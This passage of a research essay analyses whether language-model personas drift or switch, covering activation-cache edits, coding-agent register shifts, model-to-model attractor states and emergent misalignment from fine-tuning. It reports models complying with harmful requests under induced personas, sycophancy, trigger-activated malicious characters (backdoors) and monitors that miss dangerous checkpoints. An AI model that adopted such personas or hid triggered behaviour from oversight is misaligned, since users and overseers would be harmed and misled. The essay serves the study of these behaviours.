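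Beckmann and Butlin could reply that this Hitler was only a role. They distinguish personas from roles, which are shallower and layered on top. For example, an Assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, while a deeply induced Voldemort does not. In the discussion of their post, Berczi and colleagues also describe personas induced by examples as largely role-play. But this reply requires a measure of depth that doesn't depend on how hard the character is to leave. Otherwise, every character that the model leaves easily would count as a role, and no result could count against the claim that personas are sticky. Compliance with harmful requests could serve as this measure.

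The case for Aura rests mainly on the conversation in which Qwen praised the user as a pioneer. Beckmann and Butlin say that leaving this region takes active pressure. But the user encouraged Aura until the end of that conversation, so it doesn't show what Qwen would have done if the subject had changed.

### What carries a persona from one reply to the next

Two small experiments by Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the model does not keep a persona active throughout a conversation. In the first, the rerun of the Aura conversation with activation capping, the axis seemed to track the user during user turns, whichever persona was answering. If so, something has to restore the persona at the start of each reply.

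Their candidate is the attention cache. For every token, each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) computes a key, which indicates what kind of information the token holds, and a value, which contains that information. The model stores both in the cache. When it processes a later token, the head computes a query, compares it with the stored keys, and adds up the values, weighting each by how well its key matches. By Beckmann and Butlin's count, the 101st token in Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 stored values (8 heads in each of 80 layers, for 100 earlier tokens), each made up of 128 numbers.

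In the second experiment, they gave Qwen 3 32B an Aura conversation and edited the stored entries for its past replies, shifting them by about 15 per cent along the Assistant Axis in layers 32 to 47. They left the text and the entries for the user's words as they were. The edit had a large effect:

| Test | Original cache | Edited cache |
|---|---|---|
| "Who are you?", asked ten times | "ghost in the machine" in all ten answers | "language model" in all ten answers |
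| Average score on 12 further questions, from 0 (Assistant) to 9 (Aura) | 5.5 | 2.1 |

The words of the conversation were identical in both conditions, so part of the persona must have come from the stored activations. The cache could therefore plausibly carry the persona between turns. This doesn't show that the Aura persona is hard to change. If anything, it seems easy to change, since a fairly small edit changed the model's answer about its identity every time.

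Without an intervention, the cache gives a persona almost no memory beyond the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin note that providers often discard the cache when a conversation moves to another server, then rebuild it from the transcript with almost identical activations. Steering can change the cache in ways the transcript does not determine. An experimenter could steer a model for several turns, stop, and compare its next reply under the original cache with its reply under one rebuilt from the transcript. Any difference would come from the stored activations alone.

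Work on other behaviours suggests that the result would depend on how much of the cache had changed. *VERS* (2026) steered a reasoning model at paragraph breaks, which directly affected about 1 per cent of tokens. The researchers then reran 789 of the answers (1.93 million tokens) with the same text but no steering. Probabilities differed greatly between the two runs for tokens immediately after a break, but the edited cache had little effect on the probabilities of other tokens. Beckmann and Butlin edited much more of the cache, changing every token of every past reply, so the two results are compatible. The position of the edit probably matters too, because *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) guides a model's behaviour with a single edit to the stored keys and values at a chosen token.

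The text already written can also sustain a behaviour after the activations are no longer being edited. In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Liu (2026) steered single neurons and then stopped partway through the reply. Steering one neuron made a model multiply instead of add, and this behaviour continued after the steering stopped in 8 to 33 per cent of cases. Steering another made a model write in Chinese instead of English, and this continued in 83 to 100 per cent of cases.

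Liu concludes that the persistence in the second result comes from the text already written and not from a state that the neuron maintains. In a further test, Liu started replies with an opening in Chinese and applied no steering. The model continued in Chinese for 11 of 12 prompts, compared with none of 12 when it started from its normal opening. A language is easier to recognise from a few words than a persona is, so personas may depend less on the opening. The same test could still be run on personas by giving an unsteered model the start of a reply in Aura's voice and checking whether it continues as Aura.

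### How long a behaviour sustains itself

If replies help to sustain a behaviour, its presence in one turn should make it more likely in the next. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, measured this for refusal, sycophancy (agreeing with the user to please them) and hallucination. They generated 100 conversations per dataset with each of three open models, using six datasets, and estimated the probability that a behaviour present in one turn is present in the next and the probability that an absent one stays absent. If the previous turn makes no difference, the two probabilities add up to 1. Across the datasets the sum averaged 1.31, ranging from about 1.12 for hallucination to almost 1.6 for refusal.

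In a simple two-state chain, the amount by which the sum exceeds 1 is the share of the influence that survives each turn. With a sum of 1.31, about 10 per cent of the influence remains after two turns. With 1.58, roughly the figure for refusal, a third remains after two turns and 7 per cent after five. The influence therefore fades on its own, whereas a stable state would last until something disturbed it. The real decline may be somewhat slower, since Simhi and colleagues found that turns before the previous one also had some influence.

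The questions themselves probably account for part of the effect. The researchers placed similar questions next to each other, so a question that invites refusal usually followed another of the same kind. When they held the question fixed in Llama 3.1 8B and varied what came before it, the two probabilities added up to between 1.03 and 1.20. This suggests a weaker carry-over, although the figures are not directly comparable because this check used only questions that the model had responded to in both ways. Most of the carry-over disappeared in conversations that jumped between unrelated topics.

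Simhi and colleagues also looked for the cause in activation space. For each behaviour, they measured the angle between the average activation when it was present and the average when it was absent. Behaviours with larger angles persisted more (correlation 0.78), which the researchers call a "geometric trap". But the angles stayed about the same in the conversations with unrelated topics, where the persistence mostly vanished. A large angle is therefore not enough to make a behaviour persist. Behaviours with distinct representations may instead persist because the model can more easily recognise them in its earlier replies and continue them.

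### Returning to the default

Lu and colleagues' conversation with Qwen as a broker of insider information comes closer to testing whether a model leaves a persona. The instruction to play the broker stayed in the context throughout. Ordinary requests for explanations still brought the projection back to the Assistant's usual range, although it fell when the user asked about the broker's background, which Qwen had to invent.

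Judged by compliance, this broker was more than a superficial role, since Qwen had consistently given unethical information until then. But Qwen refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns of the same conversation, which fits log-odds near zero better than strong dominance by either character. The model also returned to the Assistant easily. Similarly, *ContextEcho* found that one short exchange of about 78 tokens largely restored the Assistant's manner in long coding sessions.

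However, Qwen's return does not rule out hysteresis, because a model with hysteresis would also return after a stronger push. An experimenter could test for hysteresis by asking the same questions in a conversation that began without the broker and comparing the projections turn by turn.

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) came closer to removing the influence that had produced the character. The study began with Paul, a persona that a system prompt assigned to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. After a series of automatic "heartbeat" messages asking it to check for tasks, the agent began to refer to Paul as someone else. Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repeated messages had gradually weakened the persona, but the cause was a software fault that left the persona's instructions out of the system prompt after the first turn, while the earlier conversation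 remained.

| Persona instructions | Before the test message | Sessions in which the agent treated Paul as someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Present on every turn | 1 to 15 heartbeats | 0 of 20 |
| Missing after the first turn | 1 heartbeat | 8 of 10 |
| Missing after the first turn | 15 heartbeats | 10 of 10 |
| Missing after the first turn | A conversation with a person, rich in details of the persona | 0 of 20 |
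| Missing, then restored for the test message | Heartbeats | 0 of 10 |

Once the instructions were missing, the agent reverted almost as often after one heartbeat as after 15. Reversions did not rise steadily in between (7 of 10 sessions after three heartbeats, 6 of 10 after seven), so the persona did not wear away gradually. With the same instructions missing, the agent remained Paul after a rich conversation but usually reverted after a heartbeat. The outcome was path-dependent, but the two paths left different text in the context, so a model whose behavior depends only on its context would do the same.

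In five further sessions, Fraile Navarro removed the instructions and restored them within a single conversation, and the agent returned to speaking as Paul in all five. This resembles the ideal experiment but has only two levels of push. In the switch equation, moving the push from +1 to −1 and back to +1 also returns the system to its starting state. Hysteresis would show only at levels in between, for example with shortened instructions. Removing the instructions also did not reduce the push to zero, because the agent software's own system prompt remained.

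The study also shows that an observer can easily mistake normal conversation for a return to character. In 13 of 37 affected sessions, the agent resumed normal conversation when the user contradicted it. In a larger follow-up, Fraile Navarro asked agents that had recovered in this way who was speaking. Only one of 18 answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept their instructions. The rest of the recovered agents identified as Claude, the default character, or treated Paul as a label.

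A model can move back towards its default even while steering or a user is still pushing it away. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, steered three open models towards one of two opposing values in ten-turn conversations, while a simulated user argued for the same value or the opposite one. A linear probe, trained on texts that people had labelled with values, measured which value each reply expressed. Without steering, the models preferred universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) to power, and self-direction to security. When the steering and the user favoured opposite values, the model's default value scored higher on average in 39 of 48 cases.

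In one condition, a system prompt and the user both pushed Llama 3.1 8B towards power. The model moved that way for three or four turns, then reversed, and by the seventh turn it was again expressing universalism more strongly. Fading attention to the system prompt could explain part of this, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues, but the user was still arguing for power. Adding a steering vector to the activations produced less reversion than a system prompt did, but steering in some directions made the text collapse into repetition. When such steering and the user both pushed Llama 3.1 8B towards security, the coherence of its replies averaged 28.5 out of 100, compared with 92.9 without steering. A constant value score in such text is weak evidence of a stable character.

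Some of the apparent reversion is an effect of the opening message. In one condition, Qwen3 14B's score fell from 2.10 on the first turn to between 0.1 and 0.4 on the second, but its scores also started high and declined in unsteered conversations with the same opening message. The probe is only moderately accurate, and the researchers did not check it against human judgements of the conversations. Values are also only one part of a persona, so a model could return to its preferred values while keeping an assigned name and voice.

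Where the reversion is real, it suggests that the default pulls the model back, as Lu and colleagues' idea of an Assistant attractor would predict. Reversion does not require a second stable character, because a system that follows the drift equation also returns to its default when the push weakens.

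## What longer sessions and model-to-model conversations show

Most of the experiments so far used short conversations with small open models. But people also leave models to work on software for hours, and researchers connect models to each other with no person in between. Most studies of these settings use closed models, whose activations outsiders cannot read. These studies observe only text, which is direct evidence of behaviour but only indirect evidence of activations.

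### Questioning copies of a coding session

*ContextEcho*, released in May 2026 and since expanded to cover newer models, studies coding agents, which are models that read files, run commands and edit code in a loop. The researchers collected 57 real sessions from 29 donors, most of them software projects, recorded in Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. The sessions range from 28 to 2,484 user turns. At many points in a session, the researchers gave a model a copy of the context so far, told it to set the coding task aside, and asked something like "What kind of code do you find most beautiful?" They then discarded the copy so that the question couldn't influence later answers.

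This method holds the final message constant, which the simulated conversations on the Assistant Axis did not.

For comparison, the researchers asked the same questions after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (a personal claim with no hedging) to 3 (fully assistant-like). After filler, Sonnet 4.5 said that it had no favourite programming language in the way humans do, which scored 3. Well into the session it named Python, because "the feedback loop is instant", which scored 0. The measure of change is

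Δ = average score after filler − average score after the session

In the widest comparison, 23 models from ten organisations were given the same session of 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps, and were asked five questions about coding at 12 points in it. Δ was at least 0.30 for 17 of the models. It reached 0.83 for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 and was slightly negative for three models. Lu and colleagues had seen one of these three, Llama 3.3 70B, move far from the Assistant in philosophical and therapy-like conversations, so a model that drifts easily in one kind of conversation can evidently stay steady in another.

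The change was also narrow. In six of the models that changed most, questions such as "Are we friends?" had an average Δ of 0.63, while questions such as "Who are you?" averaged only 0.09. The models still called themselves AI systems, but they wrote more personally and expressed preferences. Whether this is a change of persona is debatable, and the researchers say they measure "behavioral register". The change had practical effects. When they asked Sonnet 4.6 for a single command with no introduction, it wrote 13.8 times as much late in the session as after filler. Responses to a request for an exact piece of JSON, which leaves no room for style, were unaffected.

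All 23 models read a transcript that Claude had written, so most of them were continuing another model's replies. Across the larger collection, Claude Code sessions had about twice the effect of Codex CLI sessions on the same model. Part of the change may therefore come from models imitating the voice in the transcript. Nobody has yet tested all 23 models on their own sessions.

### A step near the start

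In the shared session, the gap was already present at the first of the 12 points and stayed roughly constant. But the first point came after 100 agent steps, so the researchers then questioned four Anthropic models at earlier steps. The table gives Δ at some of the steps they tested.

| Agent step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
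| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

Sonnet 4.6 looks most like a switch, with no gap at step 5 and almost the whole gap at step 25. However, most of these figures have a 95 per cent confidence interval of about ±0.4, and without measurements between steps 5 and 25, a single switch can't be distinguished from twenty small changes.

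The larger collection confirms that the change comes early. With Sonnet 5 answering, the gap was present a tenth of the way into the sessions and then shrank slightly, by 0.04 between the first third and the last. None of the individual curves for the 57 sessions shows a clear trend or jump, but whatever change produced the gap had already ended by the first measurement.

The method could also produce a flat curve, since most measurements gave the model a fixed window of recent text, which looks much the same at step 2,000 as at step 8,000. The researchers repeated some of the measurements with the whole session. The change from beginning to end was 0.01, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.18, so the window doesn't seem to explain the plateau.

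An early jump followed by a plateau could reflect a switch to a second stable character, or a model that simply answers differently after coding work than after filler. Two further results favour the second explanation. A shuffled version of the session and a session from an unrelated project both had almost the same effect as the real one, with differences of less than 0.02. The particular history hardly mattered, as long as the context was real agent work. The first few steps are enough to establish that, and the next thousand add little.

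The other result concerns compaction, in which the software replaces the older part of a long session with a summary. If the change had built up over thousands of steps, compaction should have undone some of it. Over 169 compactions, the average change in the gap was −0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. If the model instead responds to the kind of context, the gap should stay about the same, because the summary is still about coding work.

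The shuffling result is evidence against a persona that depends on the exact order of events, but it can't rule out hysteresis, because the shuffled text pushes the model in the same direction as the original. A better test would compare two sessions, one with an hour of coding followed by an equally long ordinary chat, and the other with the same two pieces in reverse order. Both sessions would end with a neutral stretch before the model's answers are compared.

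The scores plateaued near the middle of the scale, averaging 1.40 for Haiku 4.5 and 1.67 for Sonnet 4.6. These averages could reflect a stable intermediate manner, which would suit drift, or a mixture of answers at the two ends. They certainly also combine questions that score differently. In one check on Sonnet 4.5, a question about a frustrating bug averaged 0.20 and one about redesigning itself averaged 1.00. The researchers have released the individual scores, so anyone can check whether repeated answers to one question cluster around a middle value or split between 0 and 3.

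### The reminder exchange

In the short exchange that restored the Assistant's manner, the model is first told that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user, then asked for a bare command and shown an example. To find out how much of the effect came from the content, the researchers replaced this exchange in ten sessions with other short exchanges that had the same structure. Sonnet 5 answered the questions.

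| Inserted before the question | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Exchange about headings for notes | 1.90 |
| Exchange about unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Exchange about short numbered lists | 2.16 |
| The reminder | 2.91 |
| The reminder's instructions, before the session and again before the question | 2.99 |

Between a quarter and just under half of the improvement came from exchanges that never mentioned the model's identity. Apparently, any brief, disciplined exchange moves the model partway back to a plainer manner, which is again consistent with the model responding to the kind of text it is given.

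The reminder tells the model that it has no aesthetic preferences, and the judge gives high marks to answers that disclaim them, so the rest of the improvement should not be read as a return to the default. In the shared session, Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.47 after filler, 0.83 after the session and 3.00 with the reminder, well above its starting point. Opus 4.1, which had not changed during the session, still rose from 0.93 to 2.77 with the reminder. Because the reminder raises scores this much whether or not a model has drifted, its effect is weak evidence of how the model would behave once the push towards the personal manner stopped.

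The result weakens any claim that the new manner is hard to reverse. About 78 tokens outweighed a context hundreds of times longer in real sessions, and their effect lasted. Sonnet 4.5 still scored 3 on every question after 20 further turns, and Sonnet 5 stayed near the top of the scale about 100 messages later. By contrast, the effect of restating the session's original goal faded over the same distance.

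### When the measurements disagree

All these scores depend on the judge. With Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the average gap for Sonnet 5 over the 57 sessions was 0.165, but across five judges the average ranged from −0.116 to 0.166. When the researchers combined the Sonnet judge with a GPT judge, the gap was 0.025, which was not clearly different from zero. It is therefore unclear whether there is any effect for Sonnet 5.

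Larger gaps are more consistent across judges. On 250 answers from Haiku 4.5, two judges' scores gave gaps of 0.90 and 0.82, and all five judges' scores showed that Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 changed more than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. By the main judge's scores, newer models are not reliably steadier. Among models added in September 2026, the gap was 1.20 for Opus 5, 0.16 for Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

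Only one experiment in the study, on Qwen 3 32B, connects the text to activations. The model's answers became less assistant-like in all 57 sessions, by 0.469 on average. In a separate test, the researchers steered the model back along the Assistant Axis at layer 32. The projection rose towards the Assistant's usual range, but the judge's score did not rise and, if anything, fell by 0.24 points.

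If the axis controlled this change of manner, steering along it should have reversed the change. But the test used only four steering strengths, including zero, and the reported correlation between projection and score was −0.80. With four points, a rank correlation at least that strong in either direction occurs by chance a third of the time. Nobody checked whether steering had also made the answers less fluent. I conclude only that the projection onto the axis and the manner of the text don't always change together. The axis may still matter in long coding sessions.

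### End regions in debates between models

When two models talk, no user sets the direction, so any regular pattern has to come from the models and the opening. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. In some debates a model argued against a copy of itself, and in others two different models argued. Software converted every reply into 384 numbers that represent its meaning and wording. These numbers describe the text, not the debating models' activations. Ko and Geiping then subtracted the average for each topic so that debates on different topics could be compared.

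In debates between copies of the same model, replies from different models started in a shared region and moved apart over the turns, with each model's final replies gathering in an area of its own. Ko and Geiping measured this separation by taking the average squared distance between one model's final replies and those of the nearest other model, then dividing it by the spread of the first model's replies around their own centre. They treat a score above 1 as a sign of separation, and the scores ran from 1.50 for Nvidia's Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash.

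Unfortunately, this score is above 1 almost by definition. If *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the spreads of the two models' replies (average squared distances from their centres) and *D* is the distance between the centres, the score equals

1 + (*W*₂ + *D*²)/*W*₁

Two models with the same centre and spread would score 2, even though their regions coincided completely. Four of the eight models score below 2. Their regions may still be separate, because a model's score falls when its own spread is large, but the score can't show that they are. The plots of the final replies are better evidence of separate regions, as is the fact that selected debates ended in similar places when Ko and Geiping ran them three times.

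The repeated debates ended in similar places, but they all had the same opening. To call a region an attractor, we would also need to know that the text reaches it from other starting points. Replacing the debating roles with neutral ones gave a similar pattern, but this adds only a little evidence because it changes the start only slightly. A stronger test would have two copies of Claude Haiku take over a debate after two copies of Grok had carried it on for ten turns. If the text moved to Haiku's usual region from there, and from several other models' regions, it would be reasonable to call Haiku's region an attractor.

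Even a clear success would not settle whether personas drift or switch, because each of these regions belongs to a different model, and switching requires two stable positions within a single model.

The debates between different models come closer to testing resistance, because each model pushes the other toward its own position throughout. Ko and Geiping measured how far each model moved along a line from its usual final reply on a topic to its partner's, where 0 means no movement and 1 means reaching the partner's position. Claude Haiku moved the least, at 0.27 on average, and GPT-4.1 nano the most, at 0.67. Across 17 pairings, the distance between the two models' final replies shrank by an average of 23.6 per cent.

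These figures probably overstate the pull, because chance variation in a model's baseline can count as movement towards its partner. Suppose a model typically ends at (0, 0) and its partner at (1, 0), but the one debate used as the model's baseline ended by chance at (0, 0.5). If the partner then has no effect and the model ends at (0, 0), the formula still gives a movement of 0.2 towards the partner. A baseline at (0, −0.5) also gives 0.2, so these errors don't cancel out. The differences between models are more reliable, and the text supports them. Haiku commented on the conversation far more than the other models, and its partners began to do so too.

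Most models ended up part of the way towards their partners. These intermediate positions fit continuous drift, but they are averages over topics, so they could also come from models switching completely on some topics and not at all on others.

After each turn, the models also answered a questionnaire about their stance on the topic, and their answers did not always match their replies in the debate. Copies of Grok that argued opposite sides came to write similar replies, but their stated stances stayed far apart, so whether Grok appeared to converge depended on the measure. Gemini and GPT models moved closer on both measures. There was a similar mismatch in the coding sessions, where a change that was plain in answers about preferences barely appeared in answers about identity.

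### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

The best-known case of models falling into a pattern together is the "spiritual bliss" attractor state, which Anthropic described in its May 2025 system card (a report on a model's tests) for Claude Opus 4. It occurred in conversations between two copies of the model. According to Ko and Geiping's summary, more than 90 per cent of such conversations moved from philosophical exploration to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols with very few words. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish, the interviewer compared the end state to Buddhism or Eastern mysticism.

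A popular explanation, from Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, is that Claude has a slight bias towards spiritual subjects, which grows when two copies talk. Suppose that spiritual content makes up 1 per cent of the first reply and that each reply contains 1.2 times as much as the one before. The share reaches 6 per cent after 10 more replies, 15 per cent after 15, 38 per cent after 20 and 95 per cent after 25. This is drift, because each step follows the same rule and all the intermediate states occur.

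In this account, the model's usual manner is unstable when it talks to a copy of itself, because each copy returns what it receives in a slightly stronger form, so even a small deviation grows. The Assistant can still be an attractor in conversations with users, because ordinary requests, such as asking for a recipe, pull the model back to ordinary work.

The debates lacked evidence from other starting points, but there is some for the bliss state. The system card, as quoted by a reader of Astral Codex Ten, describes automated tests in which Opus 4 had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13 per cent of these interactions reached the bliss state within 50 turns, so conversations could reach it even when they began far from it.

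Korpman (2026), in *Did Claude Lose Religion, or Did Anthropic's Tests Miss It?*, found that later Claude models still showed spiritual behaviour in some set-ups, although they had seemed to lose it. Opus 4.5 showed it 5 per cent of the time in conversations between two copies, but 98 per cent of the time when a single copy wrote a monologue. Opus 4.6 showed a similar increase. The behaviour was rare in monologues by Opus 4.7 (12.5 per cent) and Opus 4.8 (3.5 per cent), although other prompts, such as a menu of topics, could still bring it out.

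Switching from conversation to monologue raised the log-odds of the spiritual pattern by almost 7 for Opus 4.5, more than enough to turn a rare behaviour into a near certainty. A pattern's absence from one test is therefore poor evidence that a model has lost the tendency. The monologues also show that the pattern doesn't require a second copy of the model, though some feedback remains because each new passage depends on what the model has already written. The percentages don't show how quickly each monologue became spiritual. They count one that turned spiritual in its first sentence the same as one that took pages to get there, although only the gradual change would be drift.

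Conversations between copies of newer models still tend toward certain subjects. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an unofficial summary of results in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, covers 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of seven models.

| Model | Most common topic | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | About 72% |
| Opus 4 | Consciousness | About 35% |
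| Opus 4.6 | Performativity | About 46% |
| Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | About 50% |

For Mythos Preview, the most common topic was uncertainty, at 50 per cent. According to *Section 7* of the same summary, 55 per cent of the model's conversations ended in coherent loops of comments about the conversation itself, with no bliss.

Haiku 4.5 also stood out for commenting on the conversation in Ko and Geiping's debates. It showed the same habit from two quite different starting points, an open invitation to talk and an assigned side in a political argument, which is better evidence for an attractor than three runs from one opening. But the habit doesn't show a change of persona, because Haiku could keep it up while speaking as the Assistant throughout.

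## What fine-tuning shows about gradual and sudden change

Unlike a conversation, fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so it can change the model's default character in every later conversation. Researchers can save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and test each one to see how the change developed. The change sometimes looks abrupt, but how abrupt it looks depends on what the researchers measured and how far apart the checkpoints were.

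### An adapter as a permanent push

Most of these experiments freeze the model's original parameters and train a small addition to them, called an adapter. The smallest kind, of rank 1, consists of two trained vectors, *a* and *b*. When a part of the model receives an input *h*, the adapter adds

⟨*h*, *a*⟩ *b*

to its output. The addition always lies along *b*, and the input affects only its size and sign. If ⟨*h*, *a*⟩ is about the same for every token, the adapter acts like a steering vector that is always on.

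Larger adapters often make a simple change even though they could make a more complicated one. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained Gemma 3 12B to choose consistently risky or consistently safe options, without labelling the options as risky or safe. They recorded the vectors that a rank-64 adapter in one layer added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all of these vectors lay along a single line. Training one constant vector instead of an adapter worked at least as well in tests of whether the model could describe its own attitude to risk.

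### Emergent misalignment and trait directions

The best-studied change of default character is emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws and the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the flawed code alone cannot explain it.

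In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) produced emergent misalignment in four open models by training them on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. The models gave misaligned answers 17 to 35 per cent of the time, compared with at most 0.4 per cent after training on good advice. Most of the sparse autoencoder features that changed had no obvious connection with alignment. Among those that did, features for jailbroken personas, sarcasm and role-play grew stronger, while features for refusal and the assistant's identity grew weaker. Strengthening a single jailbreak feature in an aligned copy of Gemma 3 27B made 62 per cent of its answers misaligned.

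Chen and colleagues introduced a simpler tool for following such changes in 2025, the persona vector. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extract these vectors in the usual way, by subtracting a model's activations under one prompt from its activations under an opposing one, such as prompts for a harmless and an evil character. A judge first discards answers that are incoherent or miss the intended character. In OLMo-3 7B, usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pre-training. These early vectors could still steer the finished chat model, although they pointed in a noticeably different direction from the later ones. Fine-tuning can therefore shift a model along directions that existed long before fine-tuning began.

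Movement along such a vector tracks later behaviour only roughly. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and measured them every ten steps. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6 per cent of its answers were misaligned. A predictor using an evil vector like that of Chen and colleagues missed 8 of 217 dangerous checkpoints but flagged 64 of 251 safe ones.

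Harmless training can produce false alarms of this kind because fine-tuning moves activations regardless of what it teaches. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compared 24 versions of Qwen3 8B Base, each fine-tuned on a different trait. A direction common to all of them accounted for about half the length of each shift, and no two shifts pointed in opposite directions, even for opposite traits. Part of this shared movement may come from the base model simply learning to answer questions. Still, a shift along a trait direction needs to be compared with the effect of harmless training before it counts as a change of character.

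Nghiem and colleagues made such a comparison with advice on extreme sports, pairing dangerous and sensible answers to the same questions. In Llama, training on the sensible answers moved the activations 72 per cent as far as training on the dangerous ones, but misalignment after the sensible training stayed below 0.5 per cent in all four models. Their main monitor usually distinguished the two kinds of training because it combined seven trait directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. In the main test, it missed 4 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 safe ones.

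### When the change happens during training

Turner, Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that emergent misalignment came with a sharp transition in a rank-1 adapter. To look for such a turn, one compares the adapter's vector *v*ₜ at step *t* with its positions five steps earlier and later, by taking the cosine of the angle between

*v*ₜ₊₅ − *v*ₜ and *v*ₜ₋₅ − *v*ₜ

A straight path gives −1, a right-angled turn gives 0 and a complete reversal gives +1.

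*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) repeated this test while training Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice. They saved the adapter every five steps and tested behaviour every 25. The cosine jumped at about step 200, but the jump did not match the rise in misaligned answers and did not recur in later phases of training. However, the behaviour scores appear to come from a larger adapter than the one whose path they measured, which weakens the evidence that the two changes are separate.

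The cosine can also rise when the adapter doesn't turn. Suppose that in every five steps the adapter moves a distance *s* in a constant direction and a distance *n* in a random one. The cosine is then about −*s*²/(*s*² + *n*²). If progress slows and *s* falls from 3*n* to *n*, the cosine rises from −0.9 to −0.5.

Rao and colleagues also looked for hysteresis by training a model on bad advice, then good, then bad again. At first the model seemed to resist the second round of bad advice, as if the good advice had moved it into a more stable state. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again, so most of the apparent hysteresis had come from the accidental difference in length.

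In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) followed 12 open models through about 40 steps of training on insecure code, with a checkpoint roughly every five steps. Only the two largest chat models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3 235B, became misaligned in both runs. In one DeepSeek run, the model had learned 93 per cent of the coding task by step 8, while its alignment had barely changed. Its alignment then worsened sharply. Across the seven runs with misalignment, the last safe checkpoint ranged from step 8 to step 36.

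The onset looks late partly because a checkpoint counts as safe until the model is significantly worse than a copy trained on secure code. If the gap between the two grew steadily by 0.1 points per step and the test could detect only gaps of 0.8 or more, misalignment would seem to begin at step 8. With four times as many answers, the test could detect a gap half that size, and the apparent onset would move to step 4. The sharp decline in the DeepSeek run is harder to explain this way, but each step covered 128 training examples, so many small changes could have occurred even between consecutive checkpoints.

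The timing also varied with the training data. All 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, on average after learning only 39 per cent of the task. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to the overlap between medical harm and the questions in their alignment test. They also summarise a study by Arnold and Lörch (2025) that separated the kinds of behavioural change during training. Alignment accounted for only about 3 per cent of the total change and worsened last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. A single alignment score could therefore miss a gradual change of character that begins earlier.

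Nghiem and colleagues compared the timing of internal and behavioural change. Across 24 dangerous runs, their monitor raised the alarm before misalignment passed 6 per cent in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. But they had trained the monitor to estimate the current rate of misalignment, so a perfect monitor would have raised the alarm at the same checkpoint every time. The result therefore does not show whether some other internal measure changes earlier.

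When researchers trained an adapter, the activations moved over about 60 steps, but when they trained all the parameters, the activations finished moving within ten. If checkpoints were saved only every ten steps, the change from training all the parameters would look like a single jump.

A finer measure detected change at the first training step. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compared the log-probabilities that Qwen2.5 14B assigned to a misaligned and an aligned answer to the same question. The first update on insecure code moved this difference towards misalignment slightly more than the first update on the same code framed as educational. Its effect on each group of questions also predicted how far the difference would move over the next 375 steps, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. However, most of this correlation reflected how easily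 the answers to each question moved under any training, and the model trained on insecure code never wrote more misaligned text than the one trained on the educational version. Evidently, a model can undergo a small continuous internal change without a detectable difference in what it writes.

### Characters that appear on a trigger

Fine-tuning can also leave the default character intact and attach a second one to a cue, which produces the clearest switches in behaviour. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two open models on 500 examples with a trigger phrase and a malicious answer, and 500 similar questions with no trigger and a good answer. Afterwards, the models showed the malicious character in their first reply when the trigger was present, and their answers stayed close to normal without it. Vetter and colleagues note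 that, according to Betley and others, even harmless-looking datasets can implant such hidden behaviour.

A monitor would have no gradual change to detect in the conversation before the trigger. A sudden switch doesn't require two stable states, because a trigger could add enough to the malicious character's log-odds in one message to cause it. A partial or misspelled trigger might add less and produce intermediate probabilities, but the training examples had the trigger either present or absent. To test for hysteresis, an experimenter would also need to remove the trigger from the earlier text and continue the conversation without it.

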